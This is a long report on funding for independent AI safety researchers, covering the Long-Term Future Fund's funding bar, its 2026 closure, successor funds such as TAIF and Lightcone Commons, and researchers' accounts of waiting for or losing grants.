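Bergal thought the fund had been least reliable in the months after the collapse, so people applying in early 2023 may have waited longer than the 29-day median suggests. The 54-day mean is a safer basis for planning. A researcher on a six-month grant who allowed 54 days for a reply would have had to apply for renewal after about four months of work.

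### The return to fixed rounds

In early 2025 the Long-Term Future Fund returned to fixed rounds on a trial basis. Applicants had until February 15, and the managers promised decisions by March 31 and expected to pay most grants by the end of April. They wanted to give applicants a predictable timetable and to reset the funding bar. The managers thought there were many more good projects than a year before, but much less money for them, with more conditions attached by donors.

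Someone who applied on the last day could expect an answer in about six weeks and the money in about ten. That was slower than the old median, but applicants could at least plan around it. Anyone who missed the deadline had to wait for the next round, probably a few months later.

People who couldn't wait for the next ordinary round could use a fast track, but the managers warned that its bar would be substantially higher. A researcher who would run out of money before that round therefore had worse odds with the same proposal than one who had enough to wait.

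### Why the LTFF closed

The LTFF closed in August 2026, although it still had about $3.7 million, nearly four times its reserve in the summer of 2023. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh gave several reasons for the managers' decision to step back.

When the fund started in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety. By 2026 other funders had set up large programmes for technical research, policy, career changes and bringing people into the field. Parikh also thought the managers could do more good through other projects, such as Habryka's Lightcone Commons. If he was right about the other programmes, the closure mattered much less to applicants than it would have in 2020. It probably mattered least to people changing careers, whom several funders now wanted to support, and more to people who had worked alone for years and needed another grant to continue.

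The LTFF relied on part-time managers because Parikh believed that full-time grantmakers seldom develop a deep understanding of the work. But he acknowledged that handling many small grants requires dedicated staff, and the LTFF had difficulty combining the two.

Parikh said some unusual grants were legally complex for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that houses EA Funds. These included grants to individuals, grants to for-profit companies, and grants for work close to policy advocacy. Over time he found himself adjusting what he would consider to fit what CEA could easily handle.

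This was probably not the main reason for the closure, since most of what the LTFF funded caused CEA no difficulty, and Parikh described the issue as a matter of preference. Still, it shows that money for individuals can fall for reasons other than a shortage of donations. A charity may find it easier to pay an organisation than a researcher, even if the managers like the researcher's proposal just as much.

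The managers decided to spend up to three-quarters of the remaining money, about $2.8 million, on existing applications and other projects within the LTFF's scope, mainly through Lightcone Commons. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, went to TAIF, which EA Funds launched on the same day. Parikh did not want the new team to use the LTFF's name, because he thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of the people who had run it.

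### The Transformative AI Fund

TAIF started with about $1 million and hopes to raise several times that. At the LTFF's average of about $38,000 a grant, $1 million would pay for 26 grants, about as many as the LTFF made every six weeks in 2022. TAIF's head, Lowe Lundin, works on it full-time, and at launch it was hiring someone to assess grants with him. This should help TAIF avoid the LTFF's delays, although EA Funds warned that replies would be slower in the first few months.

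Individuals can apply to the new fund, but EA Funds' case for it is mostly about organisations. EA Funds argues that the field has many courses and fellowships that train people, but too few places to employ them. If much more money is coming, someone has to start organisations that can spend it, and a first grant of $25,000 may determine whether a pilot project happens. EA Funds also recognises that people who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead.

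This argument favours people who want to found an organisation. It is weaker for independent researchers who plan to keep working alone, because each gives the field another good researcher but not another employer. Lundin may fund such people anyway, particularly if their agenda is new. EA Funds has promised the first of its quarterly reports before the end of 2026, with a breakdown of grants by size and subject, which should give the first real indication of whether this is happening.

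### The first round of Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons began with far more money. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million, with similar amounts every three months afterwards. Jaan Tallinn, a long-standing donor to AI safety, offered $10 million if others provided the same amount. Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, offered about $5 million. Two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them, and the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund offered about $2 million each. Two smaller donors brought the total to a little over $24 million, although any of the funders could still withdraw.

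Evaluators rank the projects they would support, and funders choose which evaluators to follow or rank projects themselves. If several funders want the same project, they share its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, if one would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000. No funder or evaluator can block a grant that another wants to make, which ought to help individuals with unusual ideas.

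The platform can also help people who need money before a round ends. A funder can give someone a budget to make grants immediately. If that person gives a researcher $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to the researcher goes back into the budget. If the round awards nothing, the researcher keeps the money and the budget is not repaid. An independent researcher waiting for a renewal could use such a grant to cover the gap if someone with a budget knows and trusts their work.

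Individuals in most countries can apply, but Habryka has found it almost impossible to send money to Russia or India.

Habryka planned to announce the first recommendations by about October 23. The funders had settled the round's grants by mid-November, according to the *Lightcone Commons* website.

### Other money that individuals can apply for

Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, gives experts called regrantors a budget to give away as they choose. By 2026 they had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The average was about $15,000 a grant and $25,000 a project, which is the right scale for one person. The budget is small, though. In the cycle that began in spring 2025, at most 22 regrantors had $2.1 million to give, and $200,000 of it went to one organisation, Forethought.

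Coefficient Giving's grants to individuals are mainly for people who want to move into AI safety. Companies sometimes fund individuals too. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for technical safety research, open to independent researchers as well as academics and nonprofits. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). It pays in credits for its own computing service. These may be very useful to a researcher who already has an income, but they won't cover rent.

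The largest new programme is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025. Its budget has reached £27 million, with contributions from governments, companies and charities. In the first round it funded 60 projects out of more than 800 applications (at most 7.5 per cent), according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The three projects UK AISI gave as examples belong to a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and to professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford.

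OpenAI gave the programme $7.5 million, describing the money in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* as support for independent alignment research. OpenAI uses "independent" to mean outside the leading AI companies, so a professor with a large laboratory counts. The programme's grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, the bottom of the range is about $67,000, more than twice the LTFF's median AI safety grant. An established independent researcher might reasonably ask for $67,000 for a year, but someone who needs $20,000 to finish a paper would need another funder.

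### Whether total money can grow while small grants shrink

Total funding for AI safety and funding for people working alone can easily move in different directions, because people working alone receive such a small part of the total. In 2023 Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn mainly finances, spent about $30 million. The LTFF spent about $4.3 million. The $4.1 million gap that worried the LTFF's managers that summer was about 5 per cent of what the two larger funders spent on AI safety that year, but those funders gave mostly to organisations.

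The contrast was sharper by 2026. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. That is more than the LTFF gave away in total over nine years. Newer funds have also concentrated on organisations. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 of them in its first nine months, from December 2024 to September 2025.

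Large funders have a practical reason for doing this. Judging a $40,000 proposal may take nearly as long as judging one for $1 million, and each grant needs its own contract and payment. To spend $36 million in grants of $40,000, a funder would have to find and approve 900 people, which is probably more than the LTFF has ever funded. EA Funds expects much more money to arrive, citing the writer Nan Ransohoff's estimate that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy as a whole. Funders with that much to spend would have even less time for small applications, unless they paid other people to assess them.

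Lightcone Commons is the best reason to think that money for individuals could still grow. If it distributes $15 million to $25 million every three months, it will distribute $60 million to $100 million a year. The LTFF's grants to individuals and organisations totalled about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023, so individuals would need about 9 to 15 per cent of Lightcone's money to match that total. This seems achievable, especially since Lightcone took over so many of the LTFF's applications, but organisations with much larger budgets are competing for the same money.

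Grants to organisations also reach people who might otherwise have worked alone. A nonprofit that hires a former independent researcher gives them a salary and colleagues, and MATS passes on much of its money to fellows as stipends. For someone like Adam Shimi, who took a grant while he looked for a job, more jobs may be better than more grants. More jobs would do less for John Wentworth, who chose to work alone so he could set his own agenda.

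The new money could also disappear quickly. Stan thought that the next wave depended on two AI companies selling shares to the public. Austin Chen noted in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that Anthropic had done so by late November 2026. He also asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10 per cent from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher.

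Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI. Together they accounted for about $15 million of the $24 million on Lightcone's first list of funders. A crash could reduce giving by AI company employees and the field's established donors at the same time, as falling cryptocurrency and technology shares hurt the LTFF after FTX collapsed. Another commenter suggested that this might be acceptable, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI progress had stalled. Independent researchers would still need an income, and other funders could be short of money for the same reason.

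## Which applications a fund drops when money is short

Like the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) scored applications from -5 to +5 and funded those whose average score cleared a threshold. In principle, zero meant that a grant would do no more good than burning the money, and a negative score meant that it would do harm. The threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, then rose to 2.5, and was 2.9 by August 2023, according to a post the LTFF published that month about what extra donations would buy.

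Suppose three managers scored an application 2, 3 and 3. Its average of 2.67 would have been enough for a grant in June 2023 but not in August. Scores of 5, 2 and 2 average 3.0 and would have passed in either month, while three scores of 2.8 would have failed in August. Averaging can therefore favour an application that one manager rates very highly over one that all three rate fairly well.

The managers deliberately favored applications that one of them was excited about over those with general approval, because they thought one person's excitement was a better sign of a possible hit. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for people in AI safety. The manager in charge strongly supported the grant. Two others examined it in detail and doubted that it met the bar, but it passed a vote and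 received $99,330.

The bar also depends on how many good applications arrive. In 2023, funding every application above the old bar of 2.0 would have cost about $7.5 million every six months, more than the fund had ever spent in six months under that bar. So the managers would probably have had to raise the bar even if donations had held steady.

The fund's managers could have softened the changes by saving money in good years, but they generally spread donations over a few months at most. They didn't consider themselves experts on when to spend, they couldn't invest as boldly as a large foundation, and donors had complained in the past about funds that held on to money. As a result, applicants bore most of the effect of rises and falls in donations.

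### What each budget would have bought

To show donors where their money would go, Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications by score and added up the costs from the top. He and Zhang then picked grants at random from each budget level, and Zhang altered and blended them into fictional cases. These are the ones closest to independent alignment research:

| Money for six months | Bar | Someone the fund could add at this level |
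|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | A highly recommended PhD graduate in theoretical computer science, to study new ways that advanced models fail: $55,000 for a year |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A machine-learning PhD, to develop a new way of understanding what happens inside models: $120,000 for a year |
| $5 million | 2.5 | A recent master's graduate, to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations: $75,000 for nine months |
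| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A computer science PhD whose earlier grant for studying AI safety had produced little, to try a more theoretical subject: $85,000 for a year |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | A junior software engineer, to continue alignment research at a well-known institution: $40,000 for six months |

The bar of 2.9 fell between the second and third rows. Zhang, writing as Linch, said that by mid-September the fund had enough money for everything at the $1 million level and about half of what it would add at the $5 million level. The master's graduate would then have had roughly an even chance of being funded.

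The $1 million level also included an application from a newcomer, $7,500 for a physics PhD student to spend four months moving into AI safety. But Zhang described a common kind of borderline applicant who did much worse. This person is finishing or has just finished a degree at a leading university, has been to some reading groups or conferences, and seems above average but not exceptional. They might want a stipend of 6 to 12 months for a project that excites their mentor but not the fund's managers. Zhang thought the typical such application was just above the bar before November 2022 and slightly below it afterwards.

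### The grants on hold in 2023

In the summer of 2023, the LTFF put roughly the bottom 40 per cent of its passing grants on hold, probably those that scored between 2.5 and 2.9. The managers expected to make several of these grants once they had raised more money. Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, described holding back grants that cleared the old bar but not the new one, while trying to interest other funders in them.

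Holding grants and looking for other funders both slowed decisions. Another manager said borderline decisions took longer because the fund was now choosing between better grants. A shortage can therefore cost a researcher several weeks' income even if the fund eventually approves the grant.

Many of the people waiting were recent MATS graduates. Habryka called their applications highly time-sensitive and better than usual, and said a lack of money was holding up grants he could judge quite directly. Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher who had joined as a guest manager, wanted to fund a third to a half of the AI safety applications he had reviewed, but the fund was on course to pay for a much smaller share.

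Both men were speaking in an appeal for donations, which naturally featured the strongest cases. But Habryka also told donors that he had reservations about the LTFF and wasn't sure how useful funding beyond about $2 million would be.

One reader asked why Open Philanthropy did not fund these projects if they were so good. A grantmaker there replied that only about 10 per cent of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. Open Philanthropy had no open application for technical safety research at the time, and only one person worked full-time on grants in that area. It might fund some MATS graduates whom it found in other ways. Open Philanthropy had never assessed most of these applicants, so the hold was not evidence that it had considered and rejected them.

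### Near misses in late 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 the managers described ten more fictional cases, each based on one to three real applications that they had narrowly rejected in the previous three months or so. Together the ten requests came to $467,000, a little less than the fund spent in an average month that year. Several came from people who wanted to work independently:

- $130,000 for a year of theoretical alignment research, by someone with several well-received posts who lived in an expensive area;
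- $50,000 for nine months' work on lie detectors for language models, by someone with two workshop papers and an earlier LTFF grant;
- $25,000 to continue research on a chess-playing language model, which a previous LTFF grant had started;
- $7,000 for four months' research on how AI models learn social norms, by a recent master's graduate about to start a PhD.

The first applicant had published good work online, as people without references should do under Habryka's model. The second had used the earlier grant fairly well, but the results were not in the top 5 per cent of grantees' work from the past year. Hubinger had wanted proven researchers to have something close to tenure, but a fairly successful grant did not guarantee even nine more months of funding.

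Asking for less money might have helped some applicants. A reader pointed out that an applicant who accepted 80 per cent of their request would make the grant 25 per cent better value, perhaps enough for the fund to approve it. The managers said they made such offers fairly regularly, but that a 20 per cent cut was often unattractive to people with other options.

By the spring of 2024, Zhang and colleagues told donors, the funding bar had fallen far enough that the same ten cases would narrowly pass. A researcher with enough money to live on until then might have reapplied with much the same proposal and been funded. One who had already taken a job would have had to decide whether to leave it.

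In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more examples of applications close to its funding bar. One came from a researcher with papers in major machine-learning venues, who wanted $60,000 to continue independent work on deception in language models for six months. Another came from someone with a full-time industry job, who asked for $6,000 to spend weekends replacing parts of neural networks with readable programs. Neither applicant seems much like Zhang's borderline newcomer from 2023, so competition may have increased. The fund did not say which of the nine it had accepted, and one reader complained that this made the list hard to use.

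### Who goes first

Applicants working outside AI lost out most clearly. By September 2023 the managers had decided to spend nearly all of the fund's limited money on alignment. Some managers would have dropped every biosecurity grant if the fund had only $100,000. Alignment researchers were therefore better protected than many other applicants.

Within alignment, newcomers with ordinary credentials seem the most likely to be turned down when money is short. In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund expected to make fewer grants to people just starting out, and more to successful people changing career and to those who already had some training, such as MATS fellows. More than two-thirds of each MATS cohort usually applied, many with competitive proposals, so finishing the programme did not make an applicant stand out.

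Renewals were not the first applications the fund dropped, but a previous grant gave limited protection. Logan Smith kept getting renewals through the worst of the shortage, while the chess and lie-detector researchers did not. The difference seems to be how impressive their earlier work was.

The evidence on theoretical work is mixed. The two largest requests among the November near misses, for $130,000 and $100,000, were for mainly theoretical work, but their cost may have counted against them as much as their subject. Experimental projects missed out too. The managers also set a higher bar for mechanistic interpretability, the largely experimental study of how neural networks work internally, because other funders and employers had become keen on it.

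References probably mattered more when time and money were short. The former manager who criticised the fund's reliance on social circles, in a reply to Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, thought lack of time made that reliance worse. Applicants the managers already knew were much more likely to get money, and promising strangers were easier to miss. But a mentor's support did not guarantee a grant, as Zhang's borderline newcomer shows.

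Working alone does not seem to have been a disadvantage in itself. A reader asked whether three people who would each fall short of the bar might do better applying as a group. One fund manager thought this unlikely unless the group offered something extra, such as better mentors, and guessed that the fund, if anything, slightly favoured individuals.

These patterns are tentative. The managers wrote the cases while asking for donations, and in November they chose some of the most promising applications they had turned down. Even a fair sample of near misses would not show who was most likely to be refused. Two of the ten November cases were clearly requests for a further grant, but whether that is a lot depends on how many such requests the fund received and approved. The fictional cases also include little about how well each person suited the project, which the managers considered very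 important. The fund's real waiting list, with scores, would have been much better evidence. A reader asked the fund to publish it in September 2023 so that other donors could pay for the projects.

### Refusals for private reasons

Some projects that look good go unfunded because a funder knows something that outsiders do not. Zhang's *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023) warns new donors that a well-known, unfunded project may have hidden problems if an established funder has already turned it down.

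Zhang gives anonymised examples. One academic proposed a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang it was already common. Another applicant had produced nothing with an earlier grant and had not explained why. Managers also came across credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data and harm to colleagues. Perhaps the most common reason on Zhang's list was that the person's previous grant had produced mediocre results.

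The fund had good reasons not to publish such things, since publishing them could be unfair to applicants, break confidences and discourage others from applying. But it generally gave rejected applicants no feedback either. A researcher rejected in 2023 might have been unable to tell whether the fund was short of money or doubted their work, and so whether it was worth applying again.

Zhang wrote that managers refused applications mainly because they did not expect the results to justify the cost. Private information does not explain most refusals. Caution could also be a mistake. In one case, Zhang was still looking into mild concerns about an applicant when another funder paid for the project. As far as Zhang could later tell, none of the concerns came true.

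Someone from Manifund doubted that funders should put much effort into screening. If, out of 100 projects, one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing, funding them all produces a net 600 units of good. If two do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding them all produces a net 1,000 units of harm. The commenter thought the first case was closer to the truth, and that the best projects often look unimpressive at the start. If so, a higher bar may exclude some of the projects that a hits-based fund most wants.

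### Whether anyone else filled the gap

Zhang argued in late 2024 that no other funder did everything the LTFF did. Schmidt Futures' new AI safety programme excluded research on catastrophic risks. Programmes from governments and AI companies were often short-lived and had high minimum grants. On Manifund, applicants had to make their case in public, with no guarantee that a funder would assess it. When Zhang joined the LTFF in January 2022, people were seriously discussing closing it and giving its main functions to another organisation. Nearly three years later, many of the proposed replacements had not appeared.

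Zhang was arguing for donations to the LTFF, and the argument left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund and some European funders that Zhang knew less about. Still, Open Philanthropy's 2023 reply supports part of the argument. Zhang also acknowledged that newcomers had gained other routes into the field, including MATS, BlueDot Impact's courses and employers willing to hire junior researchers earlier.

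By 2026 the managers thought that much of the gap had closed. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh pointed to other grantmakers' large programmes, but he did not estimate how many of the LTFF's usual applicants they would accept. He still wanted individuals to have a well-known place where they could apply at any time without an introduction, as the LTFF had been, and he expected TAIF to offer roughly that.

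## What researchers report about losing or waiting for a grant

When a fund refuses a researcher or takes months to reply, the researcher has to find something else to live on. Some leave alignment, while others take a job in industry, work unpaid, join an organisation or find another funder. In several researchers' published accounts, how much money they had when the answer came seems to have mattered about as much as the answer itself.

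### Leaving alignment

Richard Möhn spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher and described the attempt in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020). He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in Kagoshima, Japan. From 2016 he did research at the local university and tried to get hired by alignment organisations, later supporting himself with part-time work. He left that job around the end of 2018, when Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, began funding him. The funding covered nine months between January 2019 and January 2020.

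Möhn budgeted $5,000 a month, or $45,000 for the nine months. He remarked that this sounds like a lot to a student but not to a software developer. The money also had to cover social insurance, time spent on accounts and tax, and savings for periods without income. When it ran out, he applied to the LTFF and the EA Foundation Fund, and both refused him. The LTFF funded only about one in six applications that year. By March 2020 he knew of no other promising funder and no alignment organisation that would employ him remotely.

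He explained what had gone wrong by describing how the requirements of independent research depend on each other. Funding gives the researcher time to study and do research, which leads to results, and to meet people, which leads to relationships. Good results persuade the current funder to continue, and good relationships let a new funder ask someone it trusts about the applicant. Either can bring in more funding, and so more time.

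Möhn's results weren't obviously good enough for Christiano to keep funding him, and he didn't know the right people well enough for them to convince the LTFF's managers of his potential. He lived far from other alignment researchers and felt he had neither the time nor the money for most trips to meet them. He also spent months of his funded time learning machine-learning basics, because his degree had left him behind people with a master's or a PhD.

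His last opportunity came from AI Safety Camp, where small teams work on research projects. It accepted him for its 2020 camp in Toronto and chose his proposal for one of the teams, which would have given him collaborators and a result. But he couldn't find the money to live on from March to May.

This account plausibly explains how a gap of a few months can end a research career, since a person without income can't do the work that would win the next grant. But it doesn't seem to fully explain why Möhn left. He thought he could return to part-time paid work, fill the gaps in his knowledge and try again, but after four years he didn't feel like it. He preferred software development, where he could tell whether his work was any good.

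He also kept changing his mind about his main mistake. Two weeks after publishing, he thought he should have spent 2016 to 2018 studying machine learning before trying to produce anything. By December 2020 he thought that learning through projects might have been fine if he had stuck to one area. In 2021 he added that if he had done so, he would have kept building relationships with its researchers. He didn't blame the funders, who he said had treated him well.

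He stopped working as an independent researcher but seems to have returned to the field in another role. From October 2020 he coordinated applications for the next AI Safety Camp. In his profile beside the LessWrong copy of *I'm leaving AI alignment*, he now tells readers how to find projects "we're sponsoring" through Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor.

### Keeping a job until the money arrives

Steven Byrnes had a similar refusal but lost much less by it. In a reply to Wentworth's guide to independent research, he wrote that he took up alignment as a hobby in about March 2019, alongside a full-time job and children, hoping at most to write helpful comments on other people's posts. He gave an introductory talk for newcomers. His first original ideas were bad, so he found others and blogged about them for about a year. Around June 2020 he started looking for money to work on alignment full-time. Like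 Möhn, he didn't want to move to another city, which ruled out most organisations.

The LTFF turned down one applicant but told him exactly what he would need before reapplying. He found the advice hard to follow in his spare time and worked through it slowly. Someone had passed his application on, and a few months later a different funder offered him a grant. He kept his job until he had the new income, so he had no gap in employment.

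Those few months would have cost Möhn $15,000 or more at his usual budget, whereas Byrnes's employer paid him throughout. Byrnes was also lucky, because many later applicants received no feedback and he had no control over who saw his application after the refusal.

A job doesn't guarantee this outcome. Möhn had worked part-time through much of 2017 and 2018 without producing anything that got him hired. Byrnes warned that some jobs take up all of a person's time and energy, and described his own hobby as exhausting.

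Savings can serve the same purpose. Another reader of Wentworth's guide had just given notice at work and had enough money for about three years, but still thought trying alignment research was a huge gamble. This reader planned to spend eight weeks on a problem and then apply for a grant. Wentworth thought 12 to 16 weeks was more appropriate, which at Möhn's budget would cost roughly $14,000 to $18,000 before the reader applied.

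Some people keep working on alignment without ever getting a grant. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* quotes a former participant who had become a postdoc in another subject and continued to think about alignment research in their spare time. Unfunded work like this may be more common than it looks, because nobody has to approve it or report on it.

### Working unpaid

The applicant who asked on Manifund for about two months of living costs had finished a contract at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, in December 2024 and had paid for everything themselves since then. Open Philanthropy had responded well to their outline of a research project in 2025 and encouraged them to work out the details, but they still had to write the full proposal and wait for a decision. Such encouragement provides no income, and it can make a person less willing to take another job.

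The sums were small because the applicant lived on $1,500 a month in Buenos Aires. The $4,000 they asked for would have lasted Möhn about three and a half weeks. The applicant planned to start interviewing for jobs outside AI safety if their savings ran low.

A MATS graduate left a machine-learning job in late 2024. He wanted to build a platform that would run AI safety experiments automatically, and he spent much of the first half of 2025 on grant applications, all of which failed. An investor eventually put in $125,000. More than half went on computing and contractors, and he worked without pay for long periods.

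By February 2026 he was burnt out and had decided to stop unless someone funded the work. Coefficient Giving was still considering a $1 million budget, which it declined that April, saying he lacked research experience. He turned to contract work on similar tools.

He was running a company, so his costs and ambitions were larger than those of most independent researchers, but his complaint about waiting applies to them too. He described grant processes that took six months, with no contact in the meantime, while he was spending $5,000 a month of his own money. At that rate, a six-month wait costs $30,000, more than the LTFF's median AI safety grant. He came to think that independent funding and a loose affiliation with some organisation might have suited the work better than founding a company, with much less administration.

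### Waiting without a date

In 2023 several LTFF applicants described waits much longer than the fund's median. One had applied at the end of April and emailed twice over the next four months without a reply. When the applicant asked about it in a public comment on the fund's grant report, someone from the fund apologised for missing the emails and sent an explanation. Another commenter had just spoken to an applicant who hadn't known that the fund was holding back some grants and now suspected that theirs was among them.

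One researcher reported waiting about ten weeks for a rejection without feedback. The fund managers had asked no questions, and the researcher wasn't sure they had understood the proposal. Another person, who had pressed the fund for an answer, learned that the managers were overwhelmed and couldn't give specific comments.

JJ Hepburn has written the fullest account of losing or waiting for a grant. He ran AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people get into the field, until it ran out of money while he was waiting for a decision from the LTFF. In the discussion of *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, he said that he was burnt out and that, even if the grant had come through, he would not have wanted to be running the project when it next needed money.

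Hepburn argued in *Uncommon career advice* that uncertainty does more harm than delay. He thought an applicant who expects an answer in 30 days and gets it in 35 is worse off than one who expects it in 90 days and gets it in 85. Published averages don't help much. If the median is 30 days and 35 have passed, the application isn't clearly late, since half of all applicants wait longer than the median, and the answer could come the next day or in another month. Hepburn lost sleep over this and worried about when he could email again without seeming pushy to the person deciding whether he kept his job.

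Hepburn objected most to the way funds treated renewals. He knew someone who had worked for a year on a grant, applied for another year and was refused, without ever meeting the people who made either decision. Hepburn thought that to the researcher this felt like "I got fired by someone I have never met", though he accepted that this might not be what was technically happening. A grant with an end date carries no promise of renewal, and a fund that treated every first grant as the start of a job would have to make fewer of them. But the comparison explains why a refused renewal can hurt much more than a refused first application.

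Hepburn's remedy was fixed rounds, with a decision date the fund could easily meet. Someone from the LTFF objected that many of its most valuable grants needed very quick answers, and that some applications took much longer to judge than others. A single date would delay answers to the easy applications, and the fund might have to refuse good ones it hadn't had time to examine. Hepburn replied that different funds should handle the different cases.

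He suggested that applicants set a private deadline and withdraw their application the day after it passed. This seems sensible for someone who has a job offer waiting, but anyone else would be giving up a chance of income for some peace of mind.

Funders have taken up part of this criticism. When the LTFF closed in August 2026, its managers promised every remaining applicant an answer. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* also commits them to telling applicants whenever they pass an application to the new fund. EA Funds declined to advertise a response time for TAIF until it was confident of meeting it. Under Hepburn's argument, giving no time is better than giving an optimistic average, although it leaves TAIF's first applicants without a date to expect a response.

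### Joining an organisation

In 2023, a data scientist with a background in neuroscience had been working on alignment full-time for about a year and a half, helped by a small LTFF grant. Since leaving a company where he had led a team, he had applied to many alignment organisations and to safety teams at AI companies, and all of them had rejected him.

One researcher had applied for another grant but wasn't happy about it, because he was sick of working alone and knew he did better in a team. He was considering a part-time job in ordinary machine learning, mainly to have colleagues. He wrote this in a comment on a post arguing that the field needed more organisations, and later added that the post had led to a good position.

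A renewal would have solved his money problem but left him just as isolated. His case also suggests that describing difficulties publicly can help, as it did for the applicant whose emails the LTFF had missed. But both had to be willing to do so in front of possible employers and funders.

Joseph Bloom had an easier time. He had been working independently for six months when two of Manifund's regrantors gave him $25,000 in July 2023 to continue for six more. He used the money to release a software library for studying the inside of AI models, and he now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) presents him as one of the organization's best results.

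### Finding another funder

Established researchers can lose their income too, but they seem to have a better chance of replacing it. In 2024 MIRI closed its team working on agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason. One member had been out of a job for a little over a month when he published *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), and he had not yet found new funding. He had mostly stopped worrying about it, for the sake of his sanity, and gone back to research.

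He also opened a page on Patreon, a site where supporters pay a monthly amount. He liked the idea of being funded by many people who valued his work, because he would not have to keep justifying it in applications. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level he then offered to make a full salary. Other readers urged him to add higher levels, and somebody soon signed up for $500 a month, or $6,000 a year. He would still have needed many more supporters at that level.

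His situation had improved a great deal by January 2026, when he published *Understanding Trust project update*. During 2025 he had raised enough in grants and donations to pay for his research through 2026, and he was already looking for money for 2027. He had also published two conference papers and supervised four people on a research project. Few independent researchers can plan that far ahead, but he had spent years at one of the field's oldest groups, and colleagues inside and outside it had told him to continue with the same research. A newcomer with one six-month grant would have had much less to show a new funder.

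Rob Long is a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. In October 2023 Joel Becker, one of Manifund's regrantors, paid him $7,200 to do research for five weeks that he would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million.

The founder who ran out of money in 2026 suspected that small grants can do more harm than good, because they keep people going without giving them enough to finish the job. Long's experience seems to conflict with this view. Hepburn agreed with the founder, and wanted funders to pay for a project fully or reject it. But the LTFF's managers fairly regularly offered applicants less than they had asked for.

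The difference is probably in what the money has to cover. $7,200 paid for five weeks of one person's time, but a sum that size would not have paid for the engineers and computing that the founder needed. An independent researcher waiting for a decision is usually closer to Long's situation, so a small grant to cover the gap may be very good value.

### What a gap costs in time and health

The most obvious effect is that less research gets done. The former MIRI researcher wrote that in the first half of 2024 he spent much of his research time on the discussions that led to his team's closure, and later on grant applications and looking for work. Long's five weeks of job applications would have taken up nearly a fifth of a six-month grant. An independent researcher will probably have to repeat some of this work every time a grant runs out, though applying to a fund that already knows their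 research may take only a day or so.

There is less evidence about health. In 2026 Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes popular in effective altruism. He discussed the results with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, most of them aged 25 to 45. Fifty-nine per cent reported some experience of burnout, and 68 per cent had trouble switching off after work. Fifty-two per cent felt that psychological difficulties at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

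With so few respondents, the burnout figure could easily be off by about 10 percentage points even if the sample had been random. It wasn't random, and people who find the work hard may have been more likely to answer. The published results also don't separate people on short grants from people with permanent jobs, so they can't show whether job insecurity made anyone's health worse.

That gap in the data led to a disagreement in the comments on *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, a 2026 post about the survey. Bene compared the results with studies of early-career academics. In one survey of 7,600 postdocs, 51 per cent had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Bene thought long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers might explain much of the distress in both groups.

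Another reader replied that academics suffer from low pay and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety is fairly well funded. If people in AI safety are just as anxious, the reader argued, the subject itself is probably making them anxious. Bene answered that much of the field also depends on temporary funding, which often lasts months, while a postdoc's lasts years. If Bene is right, the two groups have similar problems for similar reasons. Splitting the survey results by type of contract would be a good way to test this.

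### Who doesn't write about it

Public accounts leave out many of the people whose experience would be most useful. After Hepburn announced that AI Safety Support was closing, several people told him privately about their dealings with funders. Some had received grants a couple of times but disliked the process so much that they gave up their projects or left the field rather than reapply. At least one had drafted a post about it but didn't feel comfortable publishing it.

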